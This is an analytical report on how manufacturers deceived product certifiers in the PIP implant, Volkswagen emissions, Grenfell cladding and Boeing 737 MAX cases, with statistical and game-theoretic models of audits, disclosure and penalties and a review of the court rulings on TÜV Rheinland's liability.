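A surgeon at a clinic in Marseille was more persistent. In July 2008 he reported an implant that had ruptured after eight months, and in October he told the agency that he had stopped using PIP's implants. On 20 November he sent an email about the poor quality of implants from two manufacturers, without naming either, and nobody replied. In October 2009 he sent a registered letter describing 13 destroyed PIP implants and three inflammatory reactions. He then sent another reminder and received an answer on 3 March 2010, more than 15 months after his email.

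Other warnings did not reach the agency. Twenty-eight people in Nottingham brought claims against PIP in May 2006, alleging that the shells of its implants were too weak, but the French authorities did not know about these claims at the time. Afssaps' *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* adds that TÜV Rheinland did not forward its annual audit reports to the agency. These were all favourable, so they would probably have reassured it.

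On 26 November 2009 a member of the national committee on medical device incidents forwarded a tip-off to Afssaps. The tip-off included photographs of containers of a raw material that was not NuSil's, and one label showed PIP's name and town. Two weeks later the agency's director-general passed on a Paris surgeon's remark that PIP implants were rupturing unusually early.

Afssaps summoned PIP on 18 December and asked where its raw materials came from. PIP attributed the rise in incidents to higher sales, although its annual sales in France had fallen from 8,164 silicone implants in 2007 to 5,640 in 2009. The documents it sent in January mentioned only NuSil gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory from 25 to 27 January, while Afssaps was still questioning PIP, and left the certificate in force.

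In February, Afssaps staff noticed that parts of PIP's answers did not match and decided to inspect the factory. The inspection division told PIP on 11 March that it would arrive on the 16th. It gave notice because it did not suspect fraud, even though the agency's medical devices division had received the photographs more than three months earlier. But on 15 March someone sent the inspector a photograph of containers of an unapproved material called Silop, so he knew what to look for. He and a colleague discovered the fraud on the second day of the inspection. On the third, Mas admitted using PIP's own gel.

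After Afssaps suspended the implants on 29 March, health professionals reported many more ruptures. The total reached 757 by mid-January 2012, up from 78 at the end of 2009. Afssaps notes that many of the new reports concerned ruptures from 2008 or 2009. The low rupture rate that had reassured the agency was therefore partly due to under-reporting.

### Three diesel cars on American roads

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen began as a study of how well diesel emission controls worked outside the laboratory. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars on European roads emitted on average four to seven times the permitted NOx. The ICCT wanted similar measurements in the United States and commissioned West Virginia University's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions (CAFEE) to make them.

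The first contact about the project came in November 2012 through Horiba, a maker of measuring equipment, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The project was small. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000. CAFEE (2019) acknowledged in a presentation that "serendipity played a major role".

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars, labelled A, B and C. The researchers drove each car on five routes while portable equipment on board continuously measured its exhaust: a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which certifies cars for sale in that state, also tested two of the cars on rollers in its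 laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx control | Official cycle in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | NOx trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The researchers had ruled out several innocent explanations. They scanned each car for fault codes and found none. All three had covered less than 15,000 miles, so their catalysts should not have deteriorated. The team also checked the portable equipment's accuracy against CARB's laboratory instruments. Car C showed that a diesel with urea injection could meet the limit on most roads.

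The team also drove car B about 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below the limit on some flat stretches when the car was in cruise control at 120 km/h.

Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. They looked for technical causes and suggested, for example, that cleaning the soot filter might prevent car A from purging its NOx trap. When the EPA made its accusation public in September 2015, the university confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015)).

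### Seventeen months of false answers

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The statement of facts that the company agreed with the Department of Justice describes what they did next. Engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. On 28 April they briefed the quality manager who had told colleagues in 2012 to destroy a document about the software. Their presentation included the possible fines per car if the regulators discovered the defeat device. The quality manager and other managers, including the head of engine development who had approved the steering-wheel check, decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate.

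CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen offered software and hardware repairs and gave explanations that left out the real cause. At a presentation on 1 October 2014, its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems.

By then the regulators were suspicious enough to ask about Audi's larger engine too. On 27 January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 3.0-litre cars for model year 2016 until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance in a presentation on 24 March, although the engine had at least one defeat device. CARB accepted the word of the company whose conduct was in doubt and approved the cars the next day. The EPA did not accuse Volkswagen over the 3.0-litre cars until 2 November. Volkswagen replied that day that the cars had no software to alter emissions "in a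 forbidden manner". Audi conceded 17 days later that they had a defeat device, and in July 2016 it admitted that parts of two undisclosed devices met the legal definition of one.

The regulators threatened not to certify the 2.0-litre cars for model year 2016, and Volkswagen could not sell them in the United States without certification. Managers asked for a briefing, held on 27 July 2015. On 5 August, two employees met a CARB official in Michigan and again said nothing about the device. On 18 August, managers approved a script for a meeting the next day at CARB's offices in El Monte, California. They still hoped to get the new cars approved, so the script continued the concealment.

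At that meeting on 19 August, one employee ignored the instructions and explained that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers than on the road. On 3 September a senior engine manager formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that the cars had a defeat device, while giving the false impression that he had only just learned of it. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

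The road tests had shown regulators a discrepancy that Volkswagen could not explain away, but for 17 months the regulators did not know its cause. Then Volkswagen faced losing a year of American diesel sales, and an employee decided to tell the truth. The statement of facts does not make clear how much the threat of lost sales influenced the employee, but that threat did bring the matter to senior managers, who still chose to conceal the cause.

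### The deleted files

Some Volkswagen employees destroyed evidence in the two weeks between the disclosure and the formal admission. Lawyers at the American subsidiary were preparing a legal hold, an instruction to preserve all relevant documents. On 27 and 31 August an in-house lawyer in Germany told engineers that the hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete them before the hold took effect on 1 September.

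According to the Department of Justice, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. At least two of them asked staff at an engineering company half-owned by Volkswagen to do the same. On 3 September, the head of engine development took a hard drive containing managers' emails from a colleague's office, and he later asked his assistant to throw it away. Volkswagen recovered many of the deleted files during an internal investigation.

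### A fire and two crashes

The misleading fire tests of insulation and cladding came to light because of the Grenfell Tower fire in London on 14 June 2017. After the fire, the British government set up a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, which allows the chair to order people to produce documents and give evidence. Celotex, which had made most of the tower's insulation, announced in January 2018 that the wall it had tested in 2014 differed from the one described in the test report. In November 2020 a former Celotex product manager told the inquiry that the company had put fire-resistant boards in the test wall and left them out of its account of the test.

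The inquiry also examined 2004 tests of panels from Arconic, which made the tower's cladding. A folded version of the panels burned far more fiercely than a riveted one. Arconic had not given the results for the folded version to the British Board of Agrément, which certified both. The inquiry had no powers abroad, and several current and former Arconic employees in continental Europe refused to testify, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign authorities. In its final report in September 2024, the inquiry concluded that the manufacturers had been systematically dishonest.

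The FAA learned of the hazard in Boeing's aircraft well before it learned of the suspected deception. According to the Department of Justice, the FAA's training group did not find out that MCAS worked at low speed until after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. The FAA could then ask for changes to the software, but it had no way of knowing that Boeing's technical pilots had discussed the extension of MCAS to low speed in 2016. Regulators grounded the aircraft in the United States on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

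Boeing's lawyers, collecting documents for prosecutors, had the pilots' messages by January 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October. The next day, its administrator wrote to the company to demand an explanation for the delay. The Department of Justice gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure and said the company's response had "frustrated" the first six months of the criminal investigation. Without the power to compel documents, investigators might have seen only a design error and a failure to update the training group.

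### Who usually detects fraud

Research on other kinds of fraud also suggests that professional checkers find a minority of cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It attributed about 17 per cent of detections to employees, about 13 per cent each to journalists and industry regulators, about 10 per cent to auditors, and about 7 per cent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. Financial auditors are a reasonable comparison for private certifiers, since the companies they examine pay them and prepare most of the records they see.

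The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the detection of 43 per cent of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, as Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) reports. Tips exposed the same share of cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), more than three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 52 per cent of those tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent.

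Among PIP's customers and suppliers, surgeons gave the early warnings and a chemical distributor knew how much industrial oil the company bought. The figure for employees is harder to apply, because most occupational fraud is committed against an employer, who has good reason to welcome a tip. When a company deceives its certifier, the employer benefits, and an employee who reports the deception internally may be telling the people responsible. At Volkswagen, managers overruled the engineers who objected to the software. An employee in that position has to report it outside the company, which carries a much greater personal risk.

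### The frauds that nobody finds

All these percentages cover only detected frauds. If employees are good at noticing one kind of fraud and nobody notices another, a survey of known cases will make employees look more effective than they are. The same problem affects the four certification cases. PIP's implants ruptured, Volkswagen's exhaust could be measured from outside, and the other two cases involved deaths. A manufacturer whose substitute material worked adequately, or whose concealed hazard never caused an accident, might never appear in a history like this one.

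The selection of known cases is also biased against certifiers. An auditor who spots the wrong gel on a first visit can refuse the certificate, and hardly anyone outside the manufacturer and the certifier will hear about it. Well-known scandals are mostly cases that certifiers missed, so they cannot show how often certifiers succeed.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate the share of financial misconduct that goes undetected. Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so frauds already under way were more likely to be discovered.

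The reasoning can be set out in a few steps:

1. Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the chance of detecting a fraud in normal times. The share of companies caught is then *F* × *d*.
2. Among Andersen's former clients the chance of detection rose to some higher value, *D*, so the share caught was *F* × *D*.
3. Dividing the normal rate by the Andersen rate removes the unknown *F* and leaves *d* ÷ *D*.
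4. *D* cannot be greater than 1, because nobody can detect more than all the frauds. The true value of *d* is therefore no higher than this ratio.

The ratio was about one-third, so at least two frauds go undetected for every one discovered. From this, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year. That is around three times their previous estimate but within the 10 to 18 per cent range found by earlier research, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

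The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were about as likely to commit fraud as other companies. If they were more likely to, some of the extra cases would be due to more fraud rather than closer scrutiny, and the normal detection rate would be higher than one in three. The economists also count alleged misconduct and serious misreporting as fraud. Nobody has a comparable estimate for deception of product certifiers, and there is no good reason to assume that the same fraction applies.

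Afssaps did, however, run something like a very small Andersen experiment. From September 2010, after the PIP fraud, it inspected every company it could identify that made or distributed silicone breast implants for the French market. According to Afssaps and the Directorate-General for Health, two of the six manufacturers inspected received formal notices to comply. A third faced a draft order because it had made major changes without telling its notified body. Afssaps did not call any of this fraud, and it allowed the products to stay on the market after the companies promised corrections. Six manufacturers are too few to give a meaningful rate, but ordinary supervision had missed that at least one manufacturer besides PIP was making implants that differed from what its certifier had been told.

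Selection probably also affects how long these deceptions seem to last. A typical fraud in the 2026 ACFE survey lasted 12 months before detection, according to Folsom Local News, whereas the four certification cases lasted between about two years and a decade. A deception that ends within months has less time to harm enough people to become a public scandal. The periods in the table run from the first known use of the deception, or from the certificate in Arconic's case, until outsiders learned of the concealed facts.

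| Case | Time undetected | First signal | Who acted on it | What the certifier had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | About 9 years | Surgeons' reports of ruptures | Afssaps | No sign of the substitute gel |
| Volkswagen | About 7 years | University road tests | CARB and the EPA | Passing results in official tests |
| Fire tests | Nearly 4 years (Celotex); about 10 (Arconic) | Grenfell Tower fire | Public inquiry | None of the withheld Arconic results |
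| Boeing | About 2 years | Lion Air crash | FAA, then prosecutors | Flight-test staff knew of the MCAS extension; the training group did not |

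## What a clean audit, a silence and a passed test can prove

PIP passed all twelve of its audits, and Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions tests. How reassuring such results are depends on how often a dishonest company would get them too. Simple models from statistics and economics can help a certifier work this out, and can also help it decide what to conclude from silence, how heavy penalties need to be, and where to set a pass mark that companies will try to cheat.

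### One clean audit

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of fraud after a clean audit = odds before × (chance that a fraudulent company passes ÷ chance that an honest company passes)

Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 manufacturers, or 5 per cent, are committing fraud. Honest companies pass 95 per cent of audits and fail the rest over lapses such as missing signatures. Fraudulent companies, which have ten days to hide the evidence, pass 90 per cent. After one audit each, 9,025 honest and 450 fraudulent companies have a clean result. The chance that a company with a clean audit is fraudulent is therefore 450 out of 9,475, or 4.7 per cent, only 0.3 percentage points lower than before the audit.

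If the auditors arrived unannounced and fraudulent companies passed only half the time, the figure would fall to 2.7 per cent. The value of a clean audit depends almost entirely on how much more often honest companies pass than fraudulent ones.

### Ten clean audits

If the audits were independent, the certifier could apply the formula ten times. This would multiply the odds of fraud by (0.90 ÷ 0.95)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.58, and reduce the probability of fraud to 3.0 per cent. Ten announced audits would still reduce it slightly less than one surprise audit would.

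Even that is too optimistic, because a company that hid its containers successfully last year will probably manage it again this year. Suppose that four-fifths of the fraudulent companies hide their fraud well enough to pass 95 per cent of the time, as often as honest companies, while the rest are clumsy and pass 70 per cent of the time. The average is still 90 per cent, so the first audit provides as much evidence as before. But later audits mostly catch the clumsy companies, because the others keep passing as often as honest ones.

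| Clean audits in a row | Chance of fraud if audits are independent | Chance of fraud if most frauds have a reliable routine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 4.0% |

A hidden fault that affects every test in the same way can make additional good results count against a hypothesis. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but 1 per cent of pots come from potters who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time whichever country they come from. Five positive results in a row make a British origin about 95 per cent likely. After that the probability falls, reaching about 62 per cent by the twentieth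 positive, because a longer unbroken run makes it more likely that the potter added the element.

The same can happen with audits. If honest companies pass 95 per cent of audits, but companies that invent their paperwork pass 99 per cent because invented records contain no mistakes, ten clean audits raise the probability of fraud from 5 to about 7 per cent.

A real certifier can't do these sums with any confidence, because it doesn't know how often a fraudulent company that had prepared for the check would pass. Its records don't reliably show this, because every undetected fraud appears in them as an honest company.

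### Silence as bad news

A certifier must also decide how to interpret information that a manufacturer leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but may be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

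In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman reports everything.

Suppose a certifier rates heaters from 0 to 100 and every maker wants the highest possible rating. A laboratory test shows a heater's true quality, which is equally likely to be good (95), middling (50) or poor (20). Every maker has run the test but may withhold the result.

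1. If all the makers stay silent, the certifier gives each heater the average rating, 55. The makers of good heaters can get 95 by showing their results, so they do.
2. Silence now means that a heater is middling or poor, and the certifier lowers its rating for silent makers to 35. The makers of middling heaters can get 50, so they disclose too.
3. Only the makers of poor heaters are left. The certifier gives silent makers 20, and they gain nothing by hiding their results.

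Economists call this unravelling. It requires that manufacturers cannot lie, that checking a claim costs nothing, and that the certifier knows what information the manufacturer has. If these conditions held in practice, certifiers would hardly need disclosure rules, because any gap in a file would show that the manufacturer was hiding something. PIP violated the first condition by preparing false documents. The last condition fails much more often, even among companies that never state anything false. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

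### When nobody knows whether a test exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce the company's future earnings. Some managers in his model have no information and cannot prove that they have none, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

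Suppose only half of 600 heater makers have run the laboratory test. Of the 300 that have, 100 got each of the three results. The 300 untested heaters have an average quality of 55. If the 100 makers with poor results also say nothing, the 400 silent makers' heaters average (300 × 55 + 100 × 20) ÷ 400, or about 46. A maker with a middling result still prefers to disclose it and get 50. A maker with a poor result gets 46 instead of 20 by staying silent. The certifier can do nothing about this, because 46 is the correct average for the silent group.

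| Makers that have run no test | Rating for silent makers | Silent makers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | All |
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 50% | 46 | 25% |
| 90% | 54 | 7% |

In the last row, even the makers with middling results keep quiet, because silence gets them 54 instead of 50. A missing result looks less suspicious when fewer companies test. A missing report on Arconic's folded cladding panels, for example, could have meant a bad result or no test. If a register listed every test, the certifier would know which makers had results.

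Dye's certifier also has more freedom than most real ones, because it can lower a rating on suspicion alone. An EU notified body would probably struggle to justify refusing a certificate just because the file reported no failed tests.

Selective reporting causes a similar problem when a company has run several tests. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a few results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose that a heater's safety switch is equally likely to be reliable, working 99 times in 100, or unreliable, working 3 times in 10. One pass in a single test lowers the chance that the switch is unreliable from 50 to 23 per cent. If the company ran five tests and reported a single pass, the chance falls only to 45 per cent. Milgrom's buyer knows how many results exist and can allow for this, but a certifier often doesn't know how many tests were run.

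A company that tests in private may do extra research to make up for the suspicion that it reports selectively, according to a model by Henry described in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023).

### When cheating pays

Inspection games are models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who could gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. A passenger who never buys a ticket saves €3 per trip and pays €60 whenever an inspector appears, so fare dodging pays if inspectors check fewer than 5 per cent of trips. In general, cheating pays when

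gain > chance of detection × penalty

Checking tickets also costs the inspector money, which would be wasted if every passenger paid. But if nobody checked, passengers would stop paying. In the model's equilibrium, some passengers therefore still cheat, and their share equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1.50, 2.5 per cent of passengers cheat, and the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors.

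In Munich the fare, the fine and the frequency of checks roughly fitted the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. The simple model assumes that nobody knows about a check in advance, and a manufacturer with ten days' notice of an audit has more warning than the fare dodgers had.

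The rule also shows roughly how large penalties must be. PIP's substitute gel saved it nearly €1.2 million in 2009. If the chance of exposure was 5 per cent a year, only a penalty above €24 million would have made the fraud unprofitable. The court fined Jean-Claude Mas €75,000, which would not have deterred him even if he had been certain to receive it. The rest of the deterrent had to come from prison and the loss of the company.

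### Detection over several years

A small annual risk of exposure adds up over time, but so do the savings from the fraud. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of exposure is 37 per cent within nine years (1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>) and 64 per cent within 20. A fraud with that risk lasts 20 years on average and saves €24 million at PIP's rate, so the penalty needed to deter it is the same as before. If the penalty is smaller, a company can expect to be caught eventually and still profit.

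A fraud is also harder to deter once it has started. Suppose cheating saves a company €1.2 million a year but carries a 5 per cent annual risk of a €30 million penalty. The expected penalty is €1.5 million a year, more than the saving, so an honest company would not start. But a company that is already cheating could still be exposed by products it has sold, even if it stops. If stopping only lowers the annual risk to 3 per cent, another year of cheating adds €600,000 in expected penalties, half of what it saves.

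Avenhaus also analyses inspections over time. In this model, the profit from cheating grows until someone detects the cheating, which a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to do. If the penalty exceeds a full year's profit, the threat of that inspection is enough to deter cheating without earlier checks. Certification usually has no such inspection. For PIP, the closest equivalent was the gradual rupture of implants in patients.

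Inspectors can also deter more cheating by committing to a policy in advance. Avenhaus considers tests that sometimes raise false alarms. Some cheating continues if the inspector decides each time whether to check, but an inspector that always checks and credibly announces how strict it will be can choose a level of strictness at which the other side prefers to comply. Some false alarms will still occur. A certifier that fears losing clients may struggle to make such an announcement credible.

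### Who pays the penalty

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so if PIP had been worth €10 million, a €24 million fine would have cost its owners no more than a €10 million one. The annual chance of exposure would then have had to rise to 12 per cent to deter the fraud. A larger fine does not add to the deterrent if a smaller one would already bankrupt the company, so the certifier has to detect more fraud.

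The simple game also treats the company as one person, but a manager may receive a €40,000 bonus for getting a product approved while shareholders pay most of any later fine. If the risk of exposure is 5 per cent, the bonus outweighs any personal penalty below €800,000. A prison sentence may well be worse than that, but prosecutors have to prove what the individual knew. Employees can also suffer for being honest. Boeing's Mark Forkner expected to take the blame if the 737 MAX lost its level B training, so he had a reason to protect that decision whether or not he deceived anyone.

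### Setting the pass mark with cheating in mind

A certifier can change the test instead of increasing penalties. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask what the best test looks like when a manufacturer can secretly falsify its inputs, and use cars with defeat devices as an example. Their main result is that the pass mark should be higher than the standard the certifier cares about.

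Suppose heaters can have any true rating from 0 to 100, and those rated 60 or more are safe. A certificate is worth €200,000 to the maker, and falsifying the result costs €10,000 per point, so a maker will add up to 20 points. With a pass mark of 60, unsafe heaters rated between 40 and 60 are certified. With a pass mark of 80, makers of safe heaters rated between 60 and 80 falsify their results to reach 80, but for makers of unsafe heaters this would cost more than the certificate is worth. The certifier therefore approves all the safe heaters and none of the unsafe ones. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification".

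If cheating costs only €4,000 per point, heaters rated 50 or more can pass even when the pass mark is 100. The best test then gives some unsafe heaters a small chance of approval on their true results, just large enough to keep their makers from cheating. A heater rated 59 would have an 18 per cent chance. If cheating costs nothing and the certifier cannot detect it, no test of this kind provides any information.

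Detecting falsification helps a certifier most when cheating costs the manufacturer little. In a version of the model with only two levels of quality, where the certifier can see how much the manufacturer falsifies, the best test provides at least half the benefit of full information, even if cheating costs nothing. This test uses intermediate grades that are only just good enough for approval. Any cheating mixes more bad products into those grades, so the certifier stops approving products that receive them, and the manufacturer loses approvals it would otherwise have had. If the certifier can commit to rejecting any manufacturer it sees cheating, it approves every good product and no bad ones.

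The theory is useful for lawful tuning, because a regulator that knows carmakers will exploit every tolerance can set a stricter laboratory limit to compensate. It has serious problems as a response to fraud. A maker with a safe heater rated 70 fails if it refuses to cheat. Most certifiers could not defend approving unsafe products by lottery. The certifier also has to know how hard or expensive cheating is for the maker, and *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) allows for this to depend on private traits such as a talent for gaming tests or discomfort with lying.

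Perez-Richet and Skreta further assume that cheating costs more the further a product is from the pass mark. But Volkswagen could use the same software to get a slightly dirty car or a very dirty one through the test, and once engineers had written it, installing it in another car cost almost nothing. Most of the cost was the risk of punishment, which Perez-Richet and Skreta count as a cost of falsification. A stricter emissions limit would therefore have done little by itself to deter the company.

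Cetemen and Dilmé (*Dynamic Test Design*, 2026) extend this analysis to testing over time by an examiner who cannot commit to future decisions. They find that the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the examiner can test. An examiner who can commit does best to keep the test unchanged throughout the probation period, even when almost certain whether the candidate is good or bad. For a certifier, that would mean testing a manufacturer with a long clean record as thoroughly as a new one.

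## Whether a certifier must look for fraud

French criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland, its notified body. French civil courts have since ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate women who received the implants, ruling that it should have noticed the fraud. These findings are compatible, since the victim of a fraud can also have been careless. The difficult question is what the certifier had undertaken to do. If it only had to check a quality system from what the manufacturer showed it, it is not at fault for believing a convincing enough lie. If it also had to give some protection against dishonest manufacturers, being deceived may itself be a failure.

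### What the EU Court of Justice decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the wrong silicone if they had inspected delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body. The reply, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), has four parts:

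- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
- It does have a duty to be alert. If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, which include suspending or withdrawing a certificate that is no longer justified.
- The purpose of its involvement is to protect the people who end up with the device.
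- National law decides whether those people can claim compensation from a notified body that was at fault. It may not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

The first part follows from the directive's wording, under which a notified body "may" pay unannounced visits. Several parties concluded that all such measures were optional. The court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, but reasoned that their duties would be "a dead letter" if they could ignore evidence of a problem.

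The court did not explain what counts as evidence, or say whether a certifier has evidence if its auditors handled papers containing the relevant figures but never added the figures up. Much of the French litigation depended on that question.

### TÜV Rheinland in the French courts

| Date | Court | Outcome for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
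| January 2017 | Toulon, with new claimants | Liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling annulled, retrial in Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable in the 2017 case |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault upheld, Versailles ruling annulled |

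The Toulon court thought the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had an easy job because only one gel was authorised. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's commentary, the judges criticised TÜV Rheinland for never arriving unannounced and for missing that the gel bought did not match the implants made. They awarded about 1,700 women €3,000 each as a first payment, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

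The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. According to TÜV Rheinland's account, reported by Yeo (2015) in *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*, the court found that the certifier's task was to assess quality management and design from the documents and assurances that PIP submitted, and that it had no right to carry out a search. The court also found that the certifier could not have discovered the substitution whatever it did, because PIP hid the barrels, instructed its staff and falsified its accounts.

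Later courts viewed the accounts differently. In a case that the Cour de cassation reviewed in 2023, the Aix court had found from the criminal investigation that PIP deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from its computer records but left the entries for NuSil gel untouched. Those entries showed no NuSil purchases in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants concerned. At an average of 330 millilitres each, these would have required about 6,600 litres of gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

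In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence thought the certifier should have compared purchases with output, noticed the discrepancy and investigated further, in particular by arriving unannounced. The court reasoned that a surprise visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid its own gel only for the announced audits, and that asking NuSil how much it had delivered would have confirmed the suspicion. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 because their papers did not show that they had the certified model.

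TÜV Rheinland replied that the judges had reversed the order set out in *Schmitt*, under which a notified body need not examine business records until it has evidence of a problem. The judges had found their evidence in the business records. TÜV Rheinland also disputed that the comparison was simple. Auditors check a sample of orders to see whether the company follows its purchasing procedure, and do not normally total them. PIP bought seven other gels from NuSil and made several kinds of implant. To detect a shortfall, an auditor would have had to separate out one gel and one product, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders.

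This defence is reasonable for a small shortfall, but much less so for a year without purchases. Old stock could have explained the gap, but 6,600 litres is a lot, and an auditor could have asked to see it.

The Paris court also relied on other warning signs, and the Cour de cassation accepted them. Auditors had repeatedly found serious deviations in sterilisation and complaint handling, and could not check a complaints database that PIP had created in February 2006. TÜV Rheinland objected that PIP had corrected the faults and that none of them concerned the gel. The objection has some merit, since many honest factories must have recurring problems with paperwork. But the Paris court also found that staff of the French subsidiary, who carried out most of the audits, had played down the deviations and recommended keeping the certificate. The subsidiary had grown close to PIP and set the fee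 that PIP paid the German certifier.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault against both TÜV companies. It annulled the Versailles ruling, which had held that TÜV Rheinland reacted appropriately to the information it received. It also found both surviving judgments inconsistent about when the liability began. The Aix court had dated liability from April 2001, although by its own account the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. The Paris court had dated it from September 2006, which was too late for at least one distributor, because the shortfall was visible earlier.

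The Cour de cassation sent these questions to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the parties could appeal again after that court ruled. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV Rheinland's lawyer complained that everyone was pursuing the firm that had checked the procedures, while PIP, which had committed the fraud, was absent.

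The Cour de cassation addressed the subject again in January and June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), summarising the position in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, write that the certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

Individual awards have been modest. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, or €16,555 on average, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

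### Why German courts reached the opposite result

The German appeal court in Schmitt's case held that the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland was a private arrangement that did not include her, and that extending it to patients would make the certifier's liability limitless. It also found that TÜV Rheinland was not at fault, because regular announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected anything. The EU Court later contradicted the appeal court's view that certification was not meant to protect patients, but its ruling on unannounced visits was consistent with the finding of no fault. DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

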